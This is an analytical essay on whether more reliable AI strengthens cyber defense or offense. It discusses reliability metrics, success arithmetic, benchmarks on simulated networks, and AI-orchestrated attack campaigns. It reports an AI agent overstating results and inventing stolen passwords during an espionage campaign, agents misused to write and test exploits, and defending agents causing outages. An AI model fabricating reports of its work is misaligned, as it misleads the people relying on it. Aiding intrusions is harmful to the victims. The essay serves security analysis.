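# Does investment in AI system reliability strengthen cyber defense more than offense?

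## What is being made reliable, and how to tell whom it helps

Computer security is the work of keeping unauthorized people out of computers, networks and data. Attackers look for ways in, while defenders close them, watch for intruders and repair the damage. AI models now do part of this work for both sides. They can search source code for mistakes, write repairs, sort through intrusion alarms or break into servers. They often work as agents, meaning that they use tools and take many steps toward a goal. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, an October 2026 policy paper, acknowledges that the capabilities that help defenders find and fix flaws can also help malicious actors.

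Many people expect more reliable AI systems to mostly help defenders, because attackers can tolerate errors that defenders cannot. Checking this requires first specifying which property of which system improves and what counts as helping.

### Reliability and its four dimensions

Engineers have an exact definition of reliability: the probability that a system performs its intended function without failure, for a specified period and under specified operating conditions. AI agents fit this definition badly, as Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, explain. An agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route, so it is unclear what counts as a failure. Nobody can list in advance the web pages, tools and requests that an agent will meet, and the software around it keeps changing. The researchers therefore measure four kinds of behavior that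 recur in the safety standards of aviation, nuclear power and similar industries:

- Consistency means that the same task under the same conditions has the same outcome. An airline's agent that approves a refund on three tries and refuses the identical request on two more is inconsistent.
- Robustness means that performance holds up when conditions depart from the normal. If a search tool times out, a robust agent tries again or reports the gap, while a brittle one may conclude that there was nothing to find.
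- Predictability means that an agent's stated confidence matches its results, so that users know when to check. A code reviewer that reports 90% confidence and is right 55% of the time fails on this dimension.
- Safety, in a narrow sense, means that failures are mild. Two file-managing agents may both complete 80% of their tasks, yet one misplaces the odd file and the other deletes shared documents.

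Rabanser and colleagues then measured 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid 2026. The two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) were GAIA, which requires web research and work with files, and *τ-bench* (2024), which simulates a customer-service desk. They ran every task five times, and tested the agents again with reworded instructions, altered data formats and injected tool errors. Accuracy rose substantially over the period, but overall reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains on the customer-service tasks and hardly any on GAIA. The researchers conclude that "improving capability does not automatically improve reliability."

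Recent models stated their confidence more accurately and broke rules less often, but their consistency improved little. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a task and vary in which one they use.

The distinction could fade as agents improve, since an agent that never fails is automatically consistent. Rabanser and colleagues grant this but reply that agents are far from that point on realistic tasks. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied five agents much closer to it, on a benchmark where the task is to reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code. The more accurate agents were more consistent. But the agents passed 93% of their runs while reporting an average confidence of 32.1%, and their confidence was no better than guessing at separating the tasks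 they got right from those they got wrong. The sample is small, but high accuracy seems able to bring consistency without predictability.

Rabanser and colleagues studied natural variation and accidental faults but not deliberate attacks, which computer security has to address. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a reliability claim is meaningful only if it defines failure, states the operating conditions, including adversarial ones, and comes with documented evidence. For a system under attack, robustness therefore has to cover manipulated inputs too. An important example is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in what an AI model reads so that the model follows the attacker's instructions.

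### One success or an unbroken run

The value of consistency depends on how many attempts at a job must succeed. One measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits code generation, where automatic tests can pick out a program that works. *τ-bench* introduced another measure, pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, for work such as customer service, where every customer expects the right answer.

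If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds on 75% of its attempts. Such an agent has about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row and about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts. If a developer raises the success rate per attempt to 90%, the chance of three in a row rises to 73%, while the chance of at least one success rises only to 99.9%. The common expectation that reliability helps defenders more rests on this arithmetic and assumes that defenders are the ones who need to succeed every time.

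The formulas give misleading results when applied to an average success rate across tasks of different difficulty. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) consider an agent that gets a hard task 75% of the time and an easy task 25% of the time. It succeeds on 20% of attempts at the hard task and 80% of attempts at the easy one, for an average of 35%. With that average, the formulas give a 73% chance of at least one success in three attempts and a 4% chance of three in a row. Applying them to each task separately and averaging the results by how often each task occurs gives 61% and 13%. Retrying leads to success less often than the average implies because failures are concentrated on the hard task.

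Current agents show a clear gap between the two measures. On one group of 48 tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analytical work, Claude Sonnet 5 was right at least once in three attempts on 48% of tasks and right all three times on 29%. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated 50 tasks under identical conditions and found that results varied between runs on 18% of tasks for the most consistent model and 46% for the least consistent.

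### From flaw to installed patch

A vulnerability is a flaw in a system that someone can use to break its security. An exploit is working code, or a procedure, that uses a vulnerability. The flaw begins when a programmer or designer makes a mistake, and it may then go unnoticed for years. One of the older models in CERT/CC's *Events in a Vulnerability Lifecycle* labels the moment of the mistake "birth". (CERT/CC is an American center that coordinates the handling of vulnerabilities.)

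If a well-meaning researcher finds it, events follow roughly the course set out in CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*:

1. The finder reports the flaw to the software's maker, or to a coordinator such as CERT/CC.
2. The maker checks that the report is accurate and decides how urgent it is.
3. The maker develops and tests a remedy, ideally a patch, which is a change to the software that removes the flaw.
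4. The maker, the finder or the coordinator publishes the flaw and the remedy. The flaw usually receives a CVE, an entry in the public catalog of disclosed vulnerabilities.
5. The people who run the software install the patch. Until they do, their machines remain open.

An exploit can be written at almost any point after a flaw is discovered. An attacker who finds the flaw first has good reason to keep it secret, and while the maker doesn't know about it, the flaw is called a zero-day. Once the flaw is public but some machines still lack the patch, it is called an n-day. Defenders also write exploits. *Direction for Detection* (2024), a survey of automated vulnerability detection, lists building a reproducible exploit as the way to confirm that a suspected flaw is real before anyone spends effort on repairing it.

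The public record of this sequence is incomplete. In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) gathered 3,758 vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation and found dated evidence of a patch for only 15.7% of them. Most of their exploitation dates record when a catalog listed the flaw, which can be long after the first attack. So even when both dates exist, they may not show whether the patch or the exploitation came first.

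Defenders have more steps to complete than attackers. An attacker has to find a flaw and make an exploit work on a machine worth entering. Defenders have to find the flaw, confirm it, repair it without breaking anything else, and install the repair on every exposed machine, often through several organizations that have no authority over one another. A more reliable tool for one step speeds up the whole process only if that step was the bottleneck.

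### Four things an investment can make more reliable

Pan and colleagues distinguish using AI to make other things reliable from making AI itself reliable. Security spending goes to both, and it helps to divide that spending further by what it improves.

One thing that can be made more reliable is the software under attack, such as operating systems, browsers and hospital record systems. This means reducing the number of flaws or making them harder to exploit, which security engineers call hardening. AI can do some of this work, but a safer programming language or a simpler design may do as much. Hardening can prevent a vulnerability from being introduced, so that there is nothing to discover.

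Money can also go into the AI tools that defenders use to review code, write patches and sort alarms. According to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025), when such tools move from error-prone assistance to "reliable and independent" operation, people no longer have to check each important output. The tools can then do more work than the available supervisors could check, and do it faster than they could follow.

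Attackers' AI tools stand to benefit in the same way, and they may be the same tools defenders use. Defenders routinely test their own systems by breaking into them, which takes an attacker's skills. A developer who trains a general model to write and run code more consistently therefore improves both sides' tools. Researchers use formal models of the offense-defense balance to study when the two effects cancel.

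Developers also use safeguards to control who may use a model and for what. These include refusals, identity checks, account monitoring and staged access, which means giving a capable model to selected defenders before, or instead of, releasing it to everyone. *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, November 2026) reports that OpenAI built a model for finding and patching vulnerabilities and paired it with stricter guardrails against misuse.

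A safeguard can fail by letting an attacker through or by stopping a defender. Bianco (2026) argues in *The safety penalty*, on the blog of Cisco's security research group, that increasingly restrictive models delay teams responding to an intrusion, while their adversaries work without such limits. Making a safeguard more reliable means reducing both kinds of error, not just making it stricter. The value of a more reliable safeguard also depends on who controls the model. As Lohn points out, a provider that runs a model as a service can turn clients away and log what they do, but it has little control over capable models that anyone can run on private machines.

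### The test

An investment favors defense if it raises the ratio of what an attacker must spend, for a given chance of success, to what the defender spends. It favors offense if it lowers that ratio, and is neutral if the ratio doesn't change. Spending includes skilled labor and computing time as well as cash.

Suppose a criminal group must spend $100,000 for an even chance of breaking into a company that spends $1 million a year on security. The ratio of the attacker's cost to the defender's is 1 to 10. If a code checker costs the company another $100,000 and forces the group to spend $300,000 for the same chance, the ratio rises to 3 to 11, which favors defense. A better general-purpose agent that halves both sides' costs leaves the ratio at 1 to 10. An attack agent that no longer needs an expert's supervision might cut the group's cost to $50,000 without changing the company's, which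 lowers the ratio to 1 to 20 and favors offense. By this test, a security measure can favor offense even if it makes break-ins more expensive. If it doubles the group's original cost but triples the company's, the ratio falls to 1 to 15.

This is narrower than some accounts of the balance. Rebecca Slayton's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (Belfer Center, 2017) compares the benefits of offense minus its costs with the same difference for defense. Benefits matter, since an attacker who wants something badly enough will accept very high costs to get it. But they are subjective and hard to observe, and reliability affects them less directly than it affects costs. Costs are also hard to estimate. Lohn cites earlier work in which estimates for offensive operations differ by six orders of magnitude. No one can compute a single ratio for all of computer security from figures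 like these, but it is easier to judge which way a particular investment moves the ratio.

That direction can differ from case to case. A safeguard that stops a thrill seeker may not slow a state that has its own models. A tool that replaces scarce experts is worth more to a small clinic that cannot staff a security team around the clock, as a large bank can. The target and the defender also may not be the same party. The clinic relies on a software company's patches and perhaps on a contractor's monitoring, so spending on defense includes what those suppliers spend.

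Whom a tool helps can also change over time. OpenAI describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period in which advances in AI can give defenders an advantage that may not last. A tool that only selected defenders have can favor defense at first, then favor neither side once attackers have an equivalent.

"Defender" describes a role and implies no judgment about who is in the right. Slayton treats the United States and Israel as the offense and Iran as the defense in the Stuxnet attacks, which sabotaged Iran's nuclear enrichment facilities. Slayton estimates that the operation probably cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran and set the nuclear program back by less than three months. Any investment that made Iran's control systems harder to sabotage would have favored defense. A ransomware gang is likewise the defender when it secures its own servers against the police.

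## The view that reliability helps defenders most, because they cannot afford failure

An attacker whose tool fails can usually try again, but a defender's failed tool may have let an intruder in or shut down the service it was supposed to protect. Many analysts conclude that AI's errors handicap defenders more than attackers. If so, removing those errors should help defenders more.

### Who makes the argument, and what they conclude

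Lohn lists "Defense Requires Reliability" among the arguments that offense has the advantage. Defenders have to keep their systems running and usable, so they cannot restart machines at will or install fixes that might crash them. Attackers can achieve many of their goals with one success, so they are "more tolerant of failures". Lohn therefore expects an outsized benefit from any AI that gives defenders more confidence in new fixes or helps install them.

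Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) point out in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* that, for defenders, a false alarm can interrupt legitimate work and a single missed attack can undo the whole defense. People also have to check machine-written patches before installing them. An attacker, however, can rerun a failed attack, adjust it or aim it at another machine. As the paper puts it, "Attackers prioritize scalability, while defenders emphasize reliability." Since AI's main strength is doing more work with fewer people, it suits attackers even while it is unreliable.

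*Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, adds that errors can harm bystanders. Some attackers don't mind this, so they can release a tool without knowing how far it will spread. The report's examples did not involve AI. Stuxnet spread beyond Iran although its makers had tried to contain it. NotPetya, malware that Russia aimed at Ukraine in 2017, spread around the world and caused more than $10 billion in damage.

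Rules and procurement widen the gap because attackers, unlike defenders, don't need anyone's approval to use AI tools. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), defenders in critical sectors struggle to adopt these tools because no standard methods exist for assuring their quality.

None of these authors predicts a permanent advantage for attackers. Guo and colleagues expect AI to help attackers more in the short term, but think the advantage could shift to defenders as they automate repair and build provably secure systems. Withers calls the net advantage "not predetermined" and expects it to vary from tool to tool, and Lohn finds no single answer.

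They share the claim that unreliable AI favors attackers. That doesn't mean more reliable AI favors defenders, because attackers' tools may improve too. CSET, Lohn's research center at Georgetown University, comes closest to claiming that it does. It says defenders could gain more from AI than attackers do if AI can harden systems reliably and defenders can keep up with faster discovery of flaws. CSET considers this far from guaranteed.

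### Thirty attempts

Suppose an attacker's tool succeeds on 10% of attempts and each attempt is independent. The chance of at least one success in 30 attempts is 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%. A defensive tool that makes the right decision 95% of the time gets 30 decisions in a row right with probability 0.95^30, or about 21%. Raising the defender's rate to 99% raises that chance to 74%. Doubling the attacker's rate to 20% raises the chance of at least one success by only about four percentage points.

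That comparison understates what the attacker gains. The chance of at least one success was already close to 100% and could barely rise, but the number of attempts the attacker needs can still fall. If p is the success rate, then on average an attacker needs 1/p attempts per success and a defender makes 1/(1 − p) decisions per failure.

| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 30 | All 30 succeed | Average attempts per success | Average attempts per failure |
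|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | near 0% | 10 | 1.1 |
| 20% | 99.9% | near 0% | 5 | 1.25 |
| 90% | near 100% | 4% | 1.1 | 10 |
| 95% | near 100% | 21% | 1.05 | 20 |
| 99% | near 100% | 74% | 1.01 | 100 |

Raising a tool's success rate from 10% to 20% halves the number of attempts an attacker needs, and so halves the cost of a break-in if every attempt costs the same. That is a large gain for offense, measured by what an attacker must spend for a given chance of success. Going from 95% to 99% saves an attacker only about 4% of attempts, while it cuts a defender's error rate from 5% to 1%. The arithmetic therefore supports the claim that reliability favors defenders if tools already work most of the time, but supports the opposite claim if they mostly fail.

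The calculation also assumes that every wrong decision lets an attacker in. But one advantage of defense that Lohn lists is that an attacker has to get past all the defenses, and one may catch what another missed. If two independent layers each miss 5% of attacks, an attack gets past both 0.25% of the time. Thirty attacks then have about a 7% chance of producing a break-in, compared with 79% for a single layer. Real layers often share weaknesses, so the benefit is smaller. For example, one trick may fool both layers if they use the same AI model.

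### When it pays to let a machine act

Guo and colleagues assume that attackers strike only when they expect profits to exceed costs, and that defenders adopt protections only when the benefits exceed the costs. The same reasoning gives a rule for when to automate an action. Let B be the gain if the action succeeds and L the loss if it fails, both compared with not automating it. The expected value is

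pB − (1 − p)L,

which is positive when

p > L/(B + L).

A company might want an AI agent to disconnect any server it believes an intruder has entered. If stopping a real intrusion early saves $10,000 and disconnecting a healthy server costs $90,000 in lost business, the agent has to be right more than 90% of the time to be worth using. A criminal might gain the same $10,000 from a successful break-in but lose only $100, in computing time and a blocked account, from a failed one. The criminal's agent would therefore have to succeed only about 1% of the time to be worth using.

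Now suppose both tools improve from 85% to 95%. The company's expected result per action goes from a $5,000 loss to a $5,000 gain, so it can switch on an agent it would have kept off. The criminal was already making money and now makes about 12% more per attempt. When failure costs the defender much more than the attacker, the same improvement is worth more to the defender.

The p in this rule is how often the agent is right when it acts, which can be far lower than its overall accuracy. Suppose one alert in 100 is a real intrusion, and the agent judges 95% of both real intrusions and harmless events correctly. Out of 10,000 alerts, it would act on 95 of the 100 intrusions and 495 of the 9,900 harmless events, so only 16% of its actions would be right. At 99% accuracy, 50% would be right, and the agent needs about 99.9% accuracy to pass the company's 90% threshold. Defenders may have to wait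 through several rounds of improvement before full automation is worthwhile.

All the models tested in *OpenSec* (2026), which measures how AI agents respond to intrusions, identified the real threat when they acted, but they often acted against something harmless too. Across 40 episodes, GPT-5.2 took at least one wrong containment action (a step to cut off a suspected intruder) in 82.5%, compared with 57.5% for Gemini 3 and 45% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet's figure is lower partly because it took containment actions in only 62.5% of episodes, and in 72% of those at least one was wrong. These models date from late 2025, and newer ones may show more restraint.

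A defender can also lower the threshold by reducing the damage from mistakes. The blog post *Why AI's current weaknesses help offense first* says, "Attackers can afford to be wrong a lot. Defenders can't," but it also explains how defenders can use imperfect models. They can let a model propose hypotheses freely and then check its claims against their own records, limit how many machines it can affect, and make its actions reversible. In the example above, if the company could restore a wrongly disconnected server fast enough to cut the loss from $90,000 to $10,000, the threshold would fall from 90% to 50%.

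Reliability includes making failures milder, so investment in these controls is also investment in reliability. The controls favor defenders more clearly than a better general model does, because a company's rollback system and activity records are of little use to its attackers.

According to the post, organizations forgive people more readily than machines. An analyst who isolates the wrong computer faces a review, but an agent that makes the same mistake tends to be removed from the live system. The agent's failure therefore sets the organization back by more than the direct damage.

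### What errors have cost defenders

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, tested AI attackers and defenders against each other in 23 matches on Hack The Box, a platform for practicing security skills. In each match, two teams received identical vulnerable Linux machines, and each team had one agent defending its own machine and another attacking the opponent's. Every agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4. Defending agents had full control of their own machine, while attacking agents started with only the target's network address. Matches lasted 15 minutes, and teams lost points when their services went down.

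The 23 matches gave 46 results for each role. Defending agents patched at least one flaw in 54.3% of cases, while attacking agents gained entry in 28.3%, a statistically significant difference. The defenders' rate fell to 23.9% when success also required the services to stay fully available, and to 15.2% when it further required that no attacker had got in. Neither stricter rate differed significantly from the attackers' 28.3%.

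Agents patched a flaw 25 times but met the uptime requirement in only 11 of those cases. Defending agents often broke services by changing settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login. In ten of the 11 matches that had a winner, the teams were tied on attack points and uptime decided the result. More careful agents could have kept much of the defenders' early lead, which is the gain to expect if reliability helps defenders most.

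The experiment had too few matches to show that attack and defense are equally hard. Its results under the uptime requirement are compatible with anything from a 14-point lead for defenders to a 22-point lead for attackers. The time limit also cut off longer attacks, and people sometimes had to redirect the agents. Balassone and Mayoral-Vilches are affiliated with Alias Robotics, which develops the agent software that both sides used. Claude Sonnet 4 is well behind current models.

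*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, used a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, on larger simulated networks. On a network of 30 machines with no defender, the attacker captured 20 of 30 flags, which are planted items that prove a break-in. It captured none when defending agents could reconfigure every machine, but those agents had set the firewalls to refuse traffic. This made every server unreachable, which would be an outage at a real company.

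In another exercise, which simulated a technology company's network, the defending agent changed all the passwords for the main network but left factory passwords on the monitoring system. The attacker logged in there, found the new passwords in the activity records and took over the network. With the defense in place, the attacker needed about 12 hours instead of four and compromised six machines instead of 11, but that one oversight still let it reach its goal. In a third exercise, the defender kept the attacker out of all 15 machines, but it had a 30-minute head start and administrator passwords, and the researchers reported only one match with each defending model.

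Repairs that break things are less of a problem where good automated tests exist. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) describes a benchmark of 120 flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. A patch counts only if the exploit stops working and the program's original tests still pass. Even under that rule, the benchmark's creators concluded that finding flaws, rather than repairing them, was the main bottleneck. This may not carry over to an office network, where no test suite covers everything that employees and customers rely on.

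Defenders cleaning up after an intrusion can afford to miss little, because the intruder may return through a single entry point they overlook. *SecRespond* (2026) gave 23 models the disk contents and security alerts from ten compromised cloud machines. The models had to find every problem and plan its repair, and none did both completely for any machine. They reliably found the problems that alerts pointed to, but had trouble finding intrusions that had triggered no alert.

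The best-known recent case of a faulty defensive update is CrowdStrike's in July 2024. The company sells software that watches its customers' computers for intruders, and its update crashed machines, grounded airlines and disrupted businesses in many sectors. No AI agent or attacker was involved. When a security product runs on so many computers, a single mistake can do more damage than most attacks. Withers fears that faster attacks will push defenders toward installing patches automatically, which could cause more outages of this kind.

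Defenders also lose time to other people's AI errors. According to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), a language model can write a plausible but false vulnerability report in seconds, while an expert may need hours or days to check it. Enough of these reports can overwhelm a software project's maintainers, who are often volunteers. The paper compares the effect to a denial-of-service attack, which floods a system with requests until it can't work normally. It also warns that overworked maintainers could accept a patch in which an attacker has hidden a new flaw.

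By the threshold rule, someone who sends such a report has almost nothing to lose, because the maintainer deals with the consequences of a mistake. More reliable models would help when the sender is honest, since more of the reports would be true, but they would not stop someone who wants to waste the maintainer's time. Requiring a working exploit with each report would help with both kinds of sender, since it gives the sender more work and the maintainer a quick way to check.

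### What a failed attack costs

Attackers also lose something when an attack fails, though the argument that reliability helps defenders most assumes they lose little. Lohn notes that a failed attack can reveal the attacker's goals and tools and the servers it came from. Defenders can then block those servers, warn others and patch the flaw that the attacker tried to use.

Even a modest risk of exposure changes the arithmetic. Suppose again that each attempt has a 10% chance of success, but that each failure now has a probability d of ending the campaign. The chance of eventually succeeding is

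p/(p + (1 − p)d).

An attacker who succeeds in 10% of attempts has a 96% chance of at least one success in 30 attempts if failures never end the campaign. That chance falls to about 53% if one failure in ten ends the campaign, and to 18% if half of failures do. Doubling the success rate per attempt to 20% raises these last two figures to 71% and 33%, so attackers gain proportionally more from reliability when a failure is more likely to end the campaign.

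AI could reduce some consequences of failure for attackers and increase others. Lohn points out that autonomous attackers, unlike human ones, would not be discouraged by repeated failure and could keep trying around the clock. But more attempts would also give defenders more chances to trace the attacks and disable the machines behind them.

How much a failed attack hurts the attacker also depends on the attacker's business model. Because sophisticated exploits take so much skilled work, attackers tend either to concentrate on a few valuable targets or to strike thousands with automated tools, as *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) describes. The assumption that attackers can tolerate failure is sound for criminals who attack thousands of companies, since they lose little when one company blocks an attempt, unless its warning reaches the rest quickly.

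This argument is much weaker for a spy agency trying to enter one ministry, where a failed attempt may waste months of preparation and expose a rare exploit. If success is worth $1 million to the agency and exposure would cost it $9 million, it needs a 90% chance of success to break even, the same threshold as for the company deciding whether to let an agent disconnect servers. An intruder who wants to stay in a network for years may also have to break in again after each discovery, as Lohn observes. Such attackers need reliable tools for much the same reason defenders do, and more reliable agents could make them willing to automate operations they now leave to people.

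## The view that reliability helps attackers most, because errors limit autonomous attacks

Stealing data from a large network takes many steps, including finding a way in, taking over accounts, moving from machine to machine, locating the data and copying it out before anyone notices. An AI agent that makes frequent mistakes may manage each step some of the time and still almost never complete them all. Some analysts therefore see errors as a main obstacle to autonomous attacks, and expect attackers to gain a great deal as errors become rarer.

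Irregular, a company that tests how well AI models can hack, makes the economic case for this view in *Offense at Scale*. It thinks most security programs rely on "attacker scarcity". A software firm with 50 employees, for example, rarely faces an expert intruder, because experts are few and have more lucrative targets. If AI makes expert work cheap, that protection disappears. Irregular expects defenders to benefit from the same models but to gain less, since attackers can pick the weakest of all the points defenders have to protect. The company has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but anyone can check the arithmetic behind it.

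### Twenty steps in a row

An attacker may need only one successful attack, but every step of that attack has to succeed. Suppose an attack takes n steps, an agent gets each step right with probability p, and any mistake ends the attack. The agent then completes the attack with probability p^n. Over 20 steps, an agent that is 90% reliable per step succeeds about 12% of the time, and one that is 99% reliable succeeds about 82% of the time. Cutting the error rate to a tenth in this way also raises the number of steps an agent has an even chance of completing about tenfold, from six or seven to 69.

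The steps of a real attack differ in difficulty, and the hardest one can matter more than all the others. If an agent is 99% reliable on 19 steps and 20% reliable on the last, it completes the attack 17% of the time. Making the 19 easy steps perfect raises the completion rate only to 20%, while making the hard step 80% reliable raises it to 66%. For this reason, Irregular argues that attackers don't need full autonomy. A model that consistently gets through the steps where experts used to be the bottleneck changes the economics of an attack, even if a person directs the rest.

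The argument is weaker when failed steps are easy to retry. If the agent that succeeds 90% of the time can try each step twice, it completes each step 99% of the time. Its chance of completing 20 steps then rises from 12% to 82%, even though the agent itself hasn't improved. This works only if the agent notices that it has failed, the second try doesn't fail for the same reason as the first, and the failure doesn't change the target.

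Detection makes reliability valuable again. Lohn notes that an intruder may have to avoid triggering a firewall, antivirus software and a system that looks for unusual activity, and that a misstep at any of these stages could foil the attack. If d is again the chance that a failure ends the attack, and the agent otherwise keeps trying, the chance of completing n steps is the earlier formula for a single success raised to the power n:

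[p/(p + (1 − p)d)]^n.

For 20 steps, this gives:

| Chance that a failed try ends the attack | 50% reliable per try | 90% reliable per try | 99% reliable per try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 15% | 80% | 98% |
| 50% | near 0% | 34% | 90% |
| 100% | near 0% | 12% | 82% |

In an unmonitored network, even an unreliable agent eventually succeeds, so greater reliability only saves it time. In a closely monitored network, raising reliability from 90% to 99% turns a probable failure into a probable success. Defenders can catch more mistakes with better monitoring, or with traps such as fake passwords that only an intruder would try, but this also increases how much an attacker gains from an agent that makes few mistakes.

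Some opportunities also come only once. Lohn gives the example of a cyberattack that has to coincide with a ground invasion. Another case is an industrial network with no internet connection, where an agent may have to decide what to do without contact with its operators, who then can't correct it or send it back for another try.

Attackers can test exploits in private, where nobody sees some of their failures. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes groups experimenting with AI agents on deliberately vulnerable practice systems, apparently to make their exploits more reliable before using them. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), agents working for a Chinese-speaking group wrote exploits, tested them on laboratory copies of the target products and revised them until they worked. One such workflow produced more than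 a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Failed laboratory tests use up only computing time, so an unreliable agent can still produce a reliable exploit. But attackers rarely have a copy of the victim's whole network to practice on, so the agent's own reliability matters most once it is inside.

### How far agents get on test networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures whether models can complete long attacks on simulated networks. One network, called The Last Ones, imitates a company with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten.

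If all 32 steps were equally hard and any mistake ended the attempt, these results would correspond to about 98.4% and 96.3% reliability per step, so a difference of about two percentage points per step would double the success rate. In fact, the steps vary in difficulty and the agents could recover from mistakes, so these percentages reflect both accuracy and the ability to recover.

AISI has since built a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no attack route planted by its designers. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, December 1, 2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the results apply to someone with unrestricted access, not to an ordinary customer.

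AISI also uses shorter, self-contained tasks to estimate the length of task that the best models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long an expert would take. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later exceeded that trend. If errors occur at a constant rate during a task, doubling the length at the same success rate means halving the error rate. But new skills also let models complete longer tasks, so the trend doesn't measure reliability alone.

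Irregular gives a more direct reason to think that reliability is what weaker models lack. In *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, it compared Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, with the best American models. It found that Kimi K3 fell short more in the reliability and efficiency needed to keep a long operation going and recover from setbacks than in its knowledge of security.

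The Last Ones is easier to attack than a well-run company's network because it has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. These conditions correspond to the top row of the table above. A model that completes six in ten attacks there could do much worse on a network where defenders remove it after a failed step.

### What a success costs

An attacker who can retry as often as they like still pays for every failure. If an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, the average cost per success is c/p. Suppose each attempt takes $100 of computing and $900 of an operator's time to guide the agent and check its work. A break-in then costs $10,000 at a 10% success rate and $1,250 at 80%. If the agent becomes reliable enough to work without the operator, still succeeding 80% of the time, a break-in costs $125. Greater reliability would therefore end attacker scarcity, because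 a criminal who expects to make $5,000 from a small company would leave it alone at $10,000 per break-in but attack it at $1,250 or $125.

Other expenses limit the saving. If a ransomware gang also spends $3,000 per victim on negotiating and laundering the money, its total cost per victim falls from $13,000 to $3,125, or to about a quarter instead of an eightieth. Lohn similarly observes that a campaign stays slow if any part of it is slow.

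The cost of finding a flaw, an early step in an attack, has fallen very quickly. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* tested whether seven generally available models could find a real, critical flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. The flaw had not been in the models' training data. Eight months before the report, the best model ran for 25 hours, at a cost of $350, without finding it. Models still could not find it in May 2026, but one found it for $43 in July, and by September one found it in 13 minutes for $4.24.

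Xint sells AI tools for finding vulnerabilities, so it benefits if companies worry about this trend. The test also covered a single flaw that the researchers already knew about. An attacker searching for unknown flaws would also spend money on code that contains none, and would then need a working exploit and a victim. The browser's maker can run the same search for $4.24 too. Xint's figures make it hard to argue that the price of finding flaws will keep ordinary criminals out, but they don't show whether costs fell more for attackers or defenders.

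### When nobody has to supervise

Removing the operator gave the largest percentage saving in the example above, and it becomes possible once AI is what Lohn calls "reliable and independent". Lohn expects AI to reach this level sooner for common tasks with many examples and written procedures than for work that requires originality. If so, routine break-ins would become autonomous before novel ones.

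Governments may wait longer than criminals to let agents work alone, because they risk retaliation if a cyberattack goes wrong. Lohn suspects that governments would delegate some decisions only to an agent more reliable than their human experts.

Anthropic detected the best-documented attack near the boundary in September 2025. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), attributes the attack to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which used Claude against about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets, decided what data to take, and approved other important steps, such as moving from exploring a network to attacking it and using stolen passwords. In one example, Claude spent one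 to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes.

Claude frequently overstated what it had found and sometimes invented data. It reported obtaining passwords that turned out not to work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators therefore had to check every claimed result, which Anthropic calls "an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks".

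An AI agent that falsely reports success can harm an attacker more than one that reports a failure. After a reported failure, the agent can try again, but a made-up password may go unnoticed until someone uses it, and the failed login may set off an alarm. Attackers therefore have to check the agent's results, which limits how many operations they can run. If people do 10% to 20% of the work, the same staff can run at most five to ten times as many operations as they could without AI, even if they add more agents. An agent with trustworthy results would remove that limit.

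Despite the errors, the group got into several organizations before Anthropic ended the campaign by banning the group's accounts. Anthropic's report supports the claim that unreliability makes attacks take more effort, but not the stronger claim that it keeps them from succeeding. The report also relies on the company's own records and covers only its own model.

A year later, Anthropic found that the same way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state agencies to lone individuals. In most of the operations it described in September 2026, AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while people set targets and reviewed the stolen data. One Russian-speaking criminal used a workflow that re-tested whether the agents' findings gave working access before adding them to a report. Such checks, like a programmer's test suite, make an error-prone model usable with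 less supervision.

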